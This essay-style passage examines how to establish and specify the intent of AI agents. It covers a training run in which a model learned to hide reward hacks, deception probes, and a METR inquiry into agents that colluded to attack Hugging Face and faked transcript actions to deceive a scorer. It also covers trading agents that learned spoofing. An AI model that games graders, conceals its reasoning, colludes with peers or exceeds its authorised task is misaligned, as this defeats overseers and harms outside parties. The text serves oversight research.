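What a model writes also depends on what its training has rewarded. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts, also known as reward hacking, are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. As training went on, the model mentioned shortcuts much less but did not stop taking them.

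A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the details of this small run, which was not part of any production model:

| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that are associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

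Suppose the second measure tracks the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by a quarter. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the silence.

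A human suspect who learns that frank statements lead to punishment will also become less frank. But a developer can make a model less frank by mistake, and may not notice until someone compares the model's reasoning with its solutions. Before relying on an agent's written reasoning, an examiner therefore has to ask whether the agent was ever penalised in training for what its reasoning contained. Google gave the run as an example of why it does not deliberately penalise a model for the content of its reasoning.

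Even when the grader cannot see a model's reasoning, penalizing detected cheating can teach the model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead to confine what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of its adjustable numbers, and to delete that set after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could also prevent cheating that the monitors had missed.

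Models can also change what they write in their reasoning on request, for example by leaving out certain words. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist. A model with this ability does not necessarily use it to mislead. But the ability weakens an argument that examiners would like to make, that a model's reasoning must be candid because the model cannot help writing down what it is doing.

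### Inside the network

A language model computes internal numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. In the most useful experiments, they also rerun the agent with some of these numbers changed and see how its behavior differs.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a small but clear case of something like an aim. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it activated candidates for the final word, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with a different rhyme. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". The planned ending influenced the words that came before it, so it was more than an observer's interpretation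 of the text.

The study also found the model inventing its reasoning. When given a hard calculation and a user's suggested answer, it worked backwards from that answer to find intermediate steps, but its text presented them as an honest calculation. If an examiner could see that the dental chain's agent had arrived at the figure of $120,000 because it wanted a lower price, and had added the board afterwards, that would be excellent evidence of a lie. However, the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of those were far shorter than a business negotiation.

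Simpler tools look for a general sign of deception. A probe is a small program trained on labelled examples to recognise a pattern in a model's activations. In early 2025, researchers at Apollo Research built probes for a version of Meta's Llama model. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the test sets. The researchers still did not consider them reliable enough to defend against deception.

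Researchers have to create the examples a probe learns from, a weakness shared by the brain scans of volunteers carrying imaginary contraband. A probe trained on staged lies may respond to text about lying, or to fiction, and miss a false statement that an agent makes as routine bargaining. But unlike a brain scan of a suspect after the event, a probe can be applied to the original decision, because an examiner with the original model and the full log can feed in the same text again and compute the same activations.

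Researchers have also tested whether they can identify a model's goal without knowing in advance what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known biases of the system that scored it, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using interpretability tools, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

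This is encouraging, but the successful teams had both the training data and the network, and the goal had left plenty of traces in each. The seller's experts would be in the fourth team's position unless a court ordered the developer to give them more access. Interpretability can give such experts evidence on particular points, such as whether the model represented the true budget when it stated a false one, and whether changing that representation would change the message. Those points correspond fairly well to knowledge. Purpose is harder to establish, because the experts would have to find what the false statement was for, and a network may not store its aims in one place or in terms that match a statute's wording.

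### The motive for the Hugging Face break-in

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt so far to establish why AI agents did something. It concerns the July attack that led California to sue OpenAI. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

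The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited this way. Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had one of these impossible tasks.

METR concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although stealing the answers would be an obvious motive. Several pieces of evidence favour this conclusion. The agents had little use for an answer key because they had already found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. Many were also convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. They were worried that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag that they had obtained in the wrong way, which they had inferred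 from a passage in a paper about the test. Most of their earlier joint projects had been attempts to fool or tamper with such a check, and the attack grew out of those projects.

In fact OpenAI had not set up that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. An investigator who looked only at the real rules would have found the attack pointless, because it makes sense only given what the agents believed. The transcripts are better evidence of those beliefs than a later account would be, because they recorded them at the time, before anyone asked for an explanation.

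A change in circumstances that nobody arranged as an experiment also provides some evidence. An agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's targets. It assigned other agents to look for a link, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest, as a person would when a means no longer served their end. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have used up its allotted computing time.

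Many agents acted at least partly to help the group rather than to raise their own scores. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the others. One agent had a large allowance left but thought its own chances were already spoiled. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another abandoned an experiment shortly before submitting its work, because it judged the risk to its own task greater than the benefit to the group. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the shared research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

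The agents may have done some of this simply because they treated the requests and assignments they received through the board as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases. This raises a question much like the one Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked about shutdown: did an agent join because it wanted to defeat the scorer, because it wanted to help, or because another agent told it to? METR could not investigate how the training had shaped the behaviour, because that was outside the agreed scope.

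The investigators also considered whom the agents meant to deceive. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions. Wherever METR saw an agent explain this, the agent was trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not a human reader. The faked actions METR found were small, obvious trial runs. Any larger fakes would still have misled people, so under a rule that counts foreseen side effects, the agents' focus on the scorer might not have been a full defence.

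The agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR is unsure why, but suggests that they may have been unconcerned about their written reasoning because OpenAI's policy is to try not to train on it. If so, that restraint helped the investigation, whereas a lack of similar restraint spoiled the evidence in Google's training run.

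METR concludes cautiously that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer, and gives no probability. One reason for caution is that the transcripts ran to many millions of words, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. These agents made mistakes and often took the side of the agent they were reading about. One of their summaries failed to make clear that an agent had been acting maliciously and deceptively. About 5% of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the reading. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

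The investigators also could not question or rerun the research model behind the other 95% or so, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. The Decoder reports that METR thinks an incident inquiry should ask whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in different circumstances, but that question was outside this inquiry's scope. A rerun could have tested the main finding fairly directly. The investigators could have truthfully told some agents that the scorer would not read their transcripts, and changed nothing else. Agents that cared only about getting past the scorer would have submitted their flags and had no reason to attack Hugging Face. Agents that joined the attack to help their peers, or because they took the board's messages as orders, might still have attacked.

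Even without that test, the finding about the scorer seems considerably more likely than not. The agents' stated beliefs, what they already possessed and the projects they had pursued for days beforehand all support it and are consistent with one another. The evidence about why the agents cared so much about one another, or about passing an impossible test, is much weaker.

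## Writing an intent requirement into an agent's specification

METR's investigators looked for a purpose after the attack. A developer who wants to forbid a purpose in advance has to write the ban into the agent's specification and decide how to check for violations. Spoofing is a good test case, because the law already forbids it and simulated trading agents have learned to do it without being told to.

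*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) simulated a stock market with about a thousand traders. Most of them traded on private estimates of what the stock was worth, but ten fast traders predicted price changes from the visible orders. Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought stock, placed bids just below the market price, waited for other traders to push the price up, then sold its stock and cancelled the bids. Byrd then replaced this program with an agent that learned by trial and error to maximise its profit. The agent discovered spoofing on its own, mainly at the expense of the fast traders.

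The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, has said that reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd points out that an agent that learns to spoof by accident may therefore not be breaking the current rule.

Suppose a firm wants to let a similar agent trade wheat futures, but to forbid it to place orders in order to mislead other traders. The firm could write the rule in four ways:

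- a limit on cancellations, such as a requirement that every order stay open for at least one second
- a counterfactual test, which asks whether the agent would place the order if nobody could see it
- a ban on the purpose itself, which an examiner judges from all the evidence
- an objective duty of care, under which the agent must not place an order that a reasonable trader would expect to give a false impression of supply or demand

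Even if the examiner gets all the facts right, these rules treat the same orders differently:

| Order | Cancellation limit | Counterfactual test | Ban on the purpose | Duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decoy bid that the agent tries to cancel within milliseconds | Stops the cancellation | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| An honest bid that the agent tries to withdraw at once because of a news report | Wrongly stops the withdrawal | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
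| A decoy bid that stays open for an hour at a price nobody is likely to accept | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| An honest offer that the agent displays to attract buyers | Allows it | Wrongly flags it | Allows it | Allows it |
| A bid that the agent wants filled but also hopes will push the price up | Allows it | Allows it | Depends on whether a partial purpose counts | Probably allows it |
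| Cost of checking | Very low | Moderate | High | Moderate |

### Limits on cancellations

A program can enforce the one-second rule by refusing early cancellations, without anyone having to ask why the agent placed the order. The rule would have made Coscia's method unworkable, but it would also have stopped honest high-frequency traders from quickly withdrawing orders when the price moved.

An agent could also adapt to the rule by placing its decoys further from the market price, where they are less likely to be filled before it can cancel them. Byrd's hand-written spoofer worked equally well at every distance tested.

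The strictest limit is to forbid cancelling orders. When Byrd's learning agent could only buy at the going price, sell or wait, it did not spoof, and it made about $400 per simulated day, close to the $517 earned by an honest program Byrd wrote. In a real market, however, this limit would make standing offers very risky, because a trader could not withdraw them when prices changed.

Other limits reduce what a decoy can achieve. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) tests controls on individual orders, including caps on how far displayed orders can move prices. An exchange could adopt such a cap without determining anyone's purpose, but a single firm could not impose it on the traders who react to its agent.

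### Would it place the order in secret?

To apply the counterfactual test, the firm reruns a recorded situation in a simulator, tells the agent that other traders won't see its order, and checks whether the agent still places the order. A hidden order would be useless as a decoy. But an honest seller of a rarely traded contract may also want an offer to be visible, so that buyers can find it.

A better test, suggested by Ward and colleagues' definition of intent, is whether the agent would still place the order if the price were certain to move in its favour anyway. A spoofer would no longer need the decoy, while an honest seller would still want buyers to see the offer.

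Neither question identifies an agent that wants to buy 200 contracts and also hopes that its bid will raise the value of those it already holds. It would place the bid even without that hope, much as the Ohio school board would have declined to rehire Doyle anyway. Missing this agent is probably acceptable here, because its bid gives other traders true information about demand.

The main difficulty is building the simulator. Recorded prices are not enough, because they don't show how traders would have reacted to an order that was never placed. Byrd simulated the whole market partly for this reason, and partly because public market data do not show which trader placed which order. A firm has its own agent's complete log, but it still has to model everyone else's reactions, and a poor model could make a genuine order look like a decoy.

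### Judging the purpose from all the evidence

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that the law should require AI agents, at least in some settings, to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Because many offences have a mental element, the paper considers several ways to establish one for an agent. An examiner could rely on the agent's written reasoning, interpretability research, outward signs such as the agent's instructions, or all three together. The paper compares the combined approach to law professor Mihailis Diamantis's proposal for companies, in which each side presents the circumstances of an act and the fact-finder infers the most likely mental state.

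They also suggest simpler rules, such as that an agent "knows" any information it received as input while working. This rule would be easy to apply but often wrong. An agent that misread its client's budget would "know" the true figure because the file was in its input.

A ban on the purpose covers methods that nobody thought to list. If the firm forbids only decoy orders, its agent might make a series of small real trades to suggest a trend, or post a rumour about the harvest. A language-model agent can also use the ban as guidance in new situations, whereas a one-second rule would not help it decide whether to post a rumour.

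The disadvantage is that checking takes a lot of work. A trading firm could not carry out an inquiry like METR's for every order, so it would need a simpler test to choose which cases to investigate.

### The reasonable trader

The duty of care would cover Byrd's agent without anyone deciding whether such a simple learning program can intend anything. Ayres and Balkin favour this kind of standard, though they would apply it to the people in charge. An examiner would ask what the agent could observe and whether a competent trader with the same information would have expected the order to mislead.

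It is less clear whom AI agents should be compared with, since they may be much better than people at some tasks. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes another of Diamantis's proposals, under which an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than people and AI systems doing the same thing, taken together. Under another proposal, the law would require less care from a developer the more reasonably its AI system behaved.

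A comparison of rates could excuse deliberate deception. Suppose that 5 in every 100,000 wheat orders mislead other traders, mostly through carelessness. The firm's agent places only 3 misleading orders in every 100,000, but it does so on purpose whenever the stakes are high. The agent would pass the comparison, although it is more dangerous than a careless trader. The firm would also need a way to recognise misleading orders before it could count them.

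### Removing the reward for misleading

The four rules all judge what an agent does or would do. Another approach is to train the agent so that it gains nothing by misleading anyone. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate" parts of the world. It calls a part of the world delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and an agent can easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. Its example is a market price, because deliberately influencing one may be illegal manipulation.

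The method has four steps:

1. The designer draws a diagram of how the agent's action can affect its reward, and marks the delicate part.
2. The designer chooses a default action, such as placing no order.
3. The designer estimates what would have happened to the delicate part after the default action.
4. In training, the agent's score for its real action is calculated as if the delicate part had that estimated value.

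In simplified notation, the two ways of scoring an action are:

ordinary score = U(a, Z(a))

path-specific score = U(a, Z(ā))

Here a is the agent's action, ā is the default action, Z is the state of the delicate part after either action, and U is the resulting reward.

In Farquhar and colleagues' main example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10. Someone is blocking the short route, but the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short route. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, because it still responds to changes it had no reason to cause.

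Suppose the trading agent holds 1,000 shares worth $10.00 each. A decoy bid would raise the price by three cents and cost $5 in fees. Under the ordinary score, the decoy earns $25. The path-specific score is calculated as if the price had stayed at $10.00, so the decoy loses $5 and the agent has no reason to place it.

However, treating the whole price as delicate would also change the agent's honest trading. Suppose it wants to buy 1,000 shares. One large order would raise the average price it pays by four cents, and a series of small orders by only one cent. A sensible trader would use small orders, but the path-specific score ignores both increases, so the agent would place the single order to save on fees. Removing its reason to manipulate the price would also remove its reason to avoid moving the price when it trades honestly. The designer would have to remove a narrower path, such as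 other traders' reactions to orders the agent later cancels, which would require a more detailed model of the market.

With this method, nobody has to detect a bad purpose afterwards by deciding whether a particular order was a decoy. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the resulting agent does not intend to affect the delicate part, but it may still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where accidental effects are unlikely to do harm. They simulated a recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. The method slowed the change in users' preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change.

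Beyond a single step, the designer generally cannot determine from experiments alone how much of an effect travels by each path, and needs a simulator or further assumptions. The guarantee also applies only to an agent that is optimal for the altered score. A language model that learned about spoofing before it was trained to trade might still try it, so the firm would also need to test the finished agent.

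Byrd's own remedy relies on detection during training. A detector gives the agent's last twenty actions a score Θ between 0 and 1 for how much they resemble spoofing, and the agent keeps only part of its profit on a successful trade:

reward = profit × (1 − Θ)

Another version makes the agent less likely to choose any action that would raise the detector's score.

| Agent | Average daily profit | Average detector score |
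|---|---|---|
| Cannot cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 |
| No guidance | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Reduced reward for apparent spoofing | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Less likely to choose suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents make good profits without learning to spoof. But they earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not cancel, and the fast traders lost nearly 50 times as much to them. The guided agents' extra options could explain some of this. They may also have found a way to mislead the fast traders that the detector did not recognise. Their low detector scores can't rule this out, because they had trained against the same detector. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can prevent only behaviour that the detector recognises. A path-specific score does not have this weakness, because it removes the reward for moving the price whether or not the behaviour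 would be detected.

### A million runs

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false findings when the forbidden purpose is rare. Suppose the agent has that purpose in 100 of 1,000,000 runs, and a test catches 90% of those runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| Result | Runs with the purpose | Runs without it | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 999,900 | |
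| One test flags the run | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent tests both flag it | 81 | About 100 | 45% |
| Two tests with a shared weakness both flag it | 81 | About 2,080 | 4% |

After one test, more than 99 of every 100 findings are false. Adding a second test with the same error rates lowers that to slightly more than half, if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. So even a finding from both tests would not by itself meet the standard of proof in a civil case, let alone a criminal one.

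It is doubtful that the two tests are independent, for much the same reason as in the example of the shopkeeper's faulty heater. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,999 false findings involve honest orders in rarely traded contracts, and both tests use a simulator that makes such orders look like decoys. The second test then flags all 2,000, plus 1% of the other 7,999, as shown in the last row of the table. Even tests that seem different can share a weakness like this. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and a probe of its activations may both react to talk of deception, even if the agent is only discussing how to avoid another trader's decoy.

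Both tests can also miss bad runs for the same reason. If the firm investigated every run that either test flagged, two independent tests would catch 99 of the 100 bad runs, but they would also produce almost 20,000 false findings. But the ten bad runs that the first test missed may be those where the agent hid its purpose best, and the second test might miss most of them too. The firm could measure this overlap by running both tests on agents that researchers had trained to mislead.

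Byrd's detector had an error rate far below 1%. In about 522,000 test sequences, it wrongly flagged 36 and missed one case of spoofing. At those rates, the firm would catch nearly all 100 bad runs and get about 70 false findings. But all the spoofing in the test came from one hand-written program with different settings, and such spoofing is much easier to recognise than a method an agent has invented.

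The number of false findings the firm can tolerate depends on what it does with them. Ten thousand mistakes in a million runs may do little harm if a finding only delays an order by a second, but they would be intolerable if each one led the firm to shut the agent down or report someone to a regulator. The firm can also look for what the flagged runs have in common. If most of the true cases occur just before the market closes, it can test the agent thoroughly in that situation instead of judging each run alone.

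### How well the law's methods transfer

An agent is in some ways easier to examine than a defendant. The firm can keep a complete log, whereas a jury has to reconstruct events from witnesses and documents. The firm can also repeat a run with one fact changed and study the network that produced the order. It can keep the version of the agent that acted, while a defendant's memory changes before trial.

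O'Keefe et al. add that many of the mental states in law can be understood by what they do. On this view, an intention is largely a plan or disposition to promote a goal and avoid frustrating it. A program could have such a disposition even if it has no experiences. O'Keefe et al. would choose whichever way of attributing mental states best protects society, without first settling what the program's mind is like.

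Participants in the workshop on law-following AI discussed the same question. They distinguished realists, who look for the mental state a subject actually experiences, from interpretivists, who attribute whatever state best explains and predicts the subject's behaviour. In a poll, participants split evenly between the two views for humans. Lawfare reports that most preferred some form of interpretivism for AI systems, though many remained sceptical of attributing mental states to AI at all. Reruns are useful to an interpretivist because they can test whether a proposed purpose predicts the agent's choices in new situations.

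The strongest objection is that courts infer intent by relying on what people have in common. Jurors know from experience why someone might hide a body or lie to the police, but not why a language model might cancel an order or mention a budget. Courts already face a milder version of this problem with companies, since critics doubt that jurors' intuitions about people are reliable for organisations. Researchers can replace some of the missing experience with experiments, but each new model may need new ones.

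An agent's aims may also depend on its instructions more than a person's usually do. Adding one sentence to their instructions stopped several models from resisting shutdown. If the trading agent misleads others when its instructions say "maximise profit" but not when they say "trade profitably", a finding about its purpose applies only to the wording the examiner tested. The firm would have to state which instructions it had tested and retest the agent after changing them.

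Training can also teach concealment, as the accidental penalty in Google's Gemini 4 Argon research showed. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a model that learned to spoof a simulated market and disguise its orders as ordinary market making.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same danger in measures of legal compliance. Developers who train systems to do well on such a measure may inadvertently steer them towards violations that are harder to detect. The paper recommends adding tests in which people look for failures that the measure doesn't cover. The trading firm should similarly keep at least one test out of training.

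The law's methods for gathering evidence transfer to AI agents better than its assumptions about people do. The firm can compare runs, look for earlier signs of a plan and check the agent's written reasoning against its conduct. It should not assume that concealment, persistence or a convenient mistake means the same thing in an agent as in a trader.

### Preventing harm instead of assigning blame

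Mental-state requirements developed largely to decide whom the law may fairly punish. A firm that blocks an order before anyone sees it is not punishing the agent, so it does not need to be sure the agent deserves blame. It can act on weaker evidence, and it can forbid some harmless conduct if it loses little by doing so.

O'Keefe et al. emphasise this difference between preventing violations by design and punishing them afterwards. A speed bump, for example, slows every driver without anyone being prosecuted. States also constrain companies in advance by granting charters only for lawful purposes, and company directors have a duty to watch for violations. O'Keefe et al. argue that developers should likewise build agents to follow the law, because the threat of prison does not deter an agent and liability after the event may be too weak, especially when a government controls the agent.

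They also question whether the mental element is always necessary. Their example is the offence of deceptive business practices, for which a person must know that a written statement is false or be reckless about whether it is. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain property would comply with that law, whatever its mental state. They suggest that a legislature could write a version of the offence for AI agents that omits the mental element or uses an objective substitute.

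This works for false statements, which are undesirable even when nobody is to blame, but it works less well for spoofing. Without the intent to cancel, the offence consists only of placing a bid or an offer, which trading agents are built to do. The legislature would have to replace the intent with another test that separates decoys from honest orders. O'Keefe et al. suggest asking whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm, which leads back to the duty of care.

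A post from the Institute for Law & AI describes a "Fictive Approach", under which an agent's action violates a law if a human taking the same action would have violated it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that California and New York already use similar wording for some risks from advanced models, referring to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. For spoofing, however, the approach leaves open the hardest question, which is what intention to give the imaginary human, because a human who placed the same order would have broken the law only if he meant to cancel it.

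According to Lawfare, the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices cover "purposefully manipulative techniques" even when no human intended the system to manipulate people. This closes an obvious gap, but regulators must still decide how a system can be purposeful without that human intent.

Prevention also has drawbacks. People often object to perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and rules that officials rarely enforced may become oppressive when software applies them every time. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never breaks the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. Similarly, if the trading firm's agent refused every order that might conceivably mislead someone, it would be safe from a charge of spoofing but useless for trading.

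A sensible specification would therefore combine the rules. Automatic limits could stop the crudest decoys, and the duty of care could govern which other orders the agent may place. The firm could use reruns to check suspicious patterns, and fully investigate the agent's purpose only when the answer would affect the firm's response, such as whether to correct the agent's information or retrain the agent.

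### What developers ask of their models

AI developers already publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The older versions that O'Keefe et al. quote mainly concern conduct. Anthropic's 2023 constitution told its model, Claude, to prefer the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 said that models must not engage in illegal activity. Neither passage explains how to judge an act that is illegal only when the actor has a certain purpose.

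Later versions say more about aims. OpenAI's September 2025 Model Spec tells models not to pursue goals of their own, such as self-preservation, as ends in themselves. This rule concerns motive, but it would not clearly cover spoofing, because the trading agent's end is the profit its owner asked for and misleading others is only a means. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution comes closer, because it asks Claude never to try to create a false impression, including through actions or technically true statements. A decoy order would be such an attempt, since the offer itself is real.

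Kolt and colleagues accept that intent and mens rea "cannot be straightforwardly applied" to AI systems, and think the law itself may have to change. They want agents to respect a rule's purpose as well as its wording, rather than look for loopholes. They raise the possibility that an agent might accept the law as a standard for its own decisions instead of merely avoiding penalties. Such a trading agent would refuse to place a decoy even if it was sure nobody would detect it.

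Publishing a specification does not show that a model follows it. O'Keefe et al. say it is unclear how well deployed systems obey the law or reason about their legal duties. Outsiders also do not always know which instructions a deployed model has received. Kolt et al. propose giving outside researchers a right to see the specification and standing instructions that a developer actually uses, with trade secrets removed if necessary. They also want independent groups to test systems before and after release.
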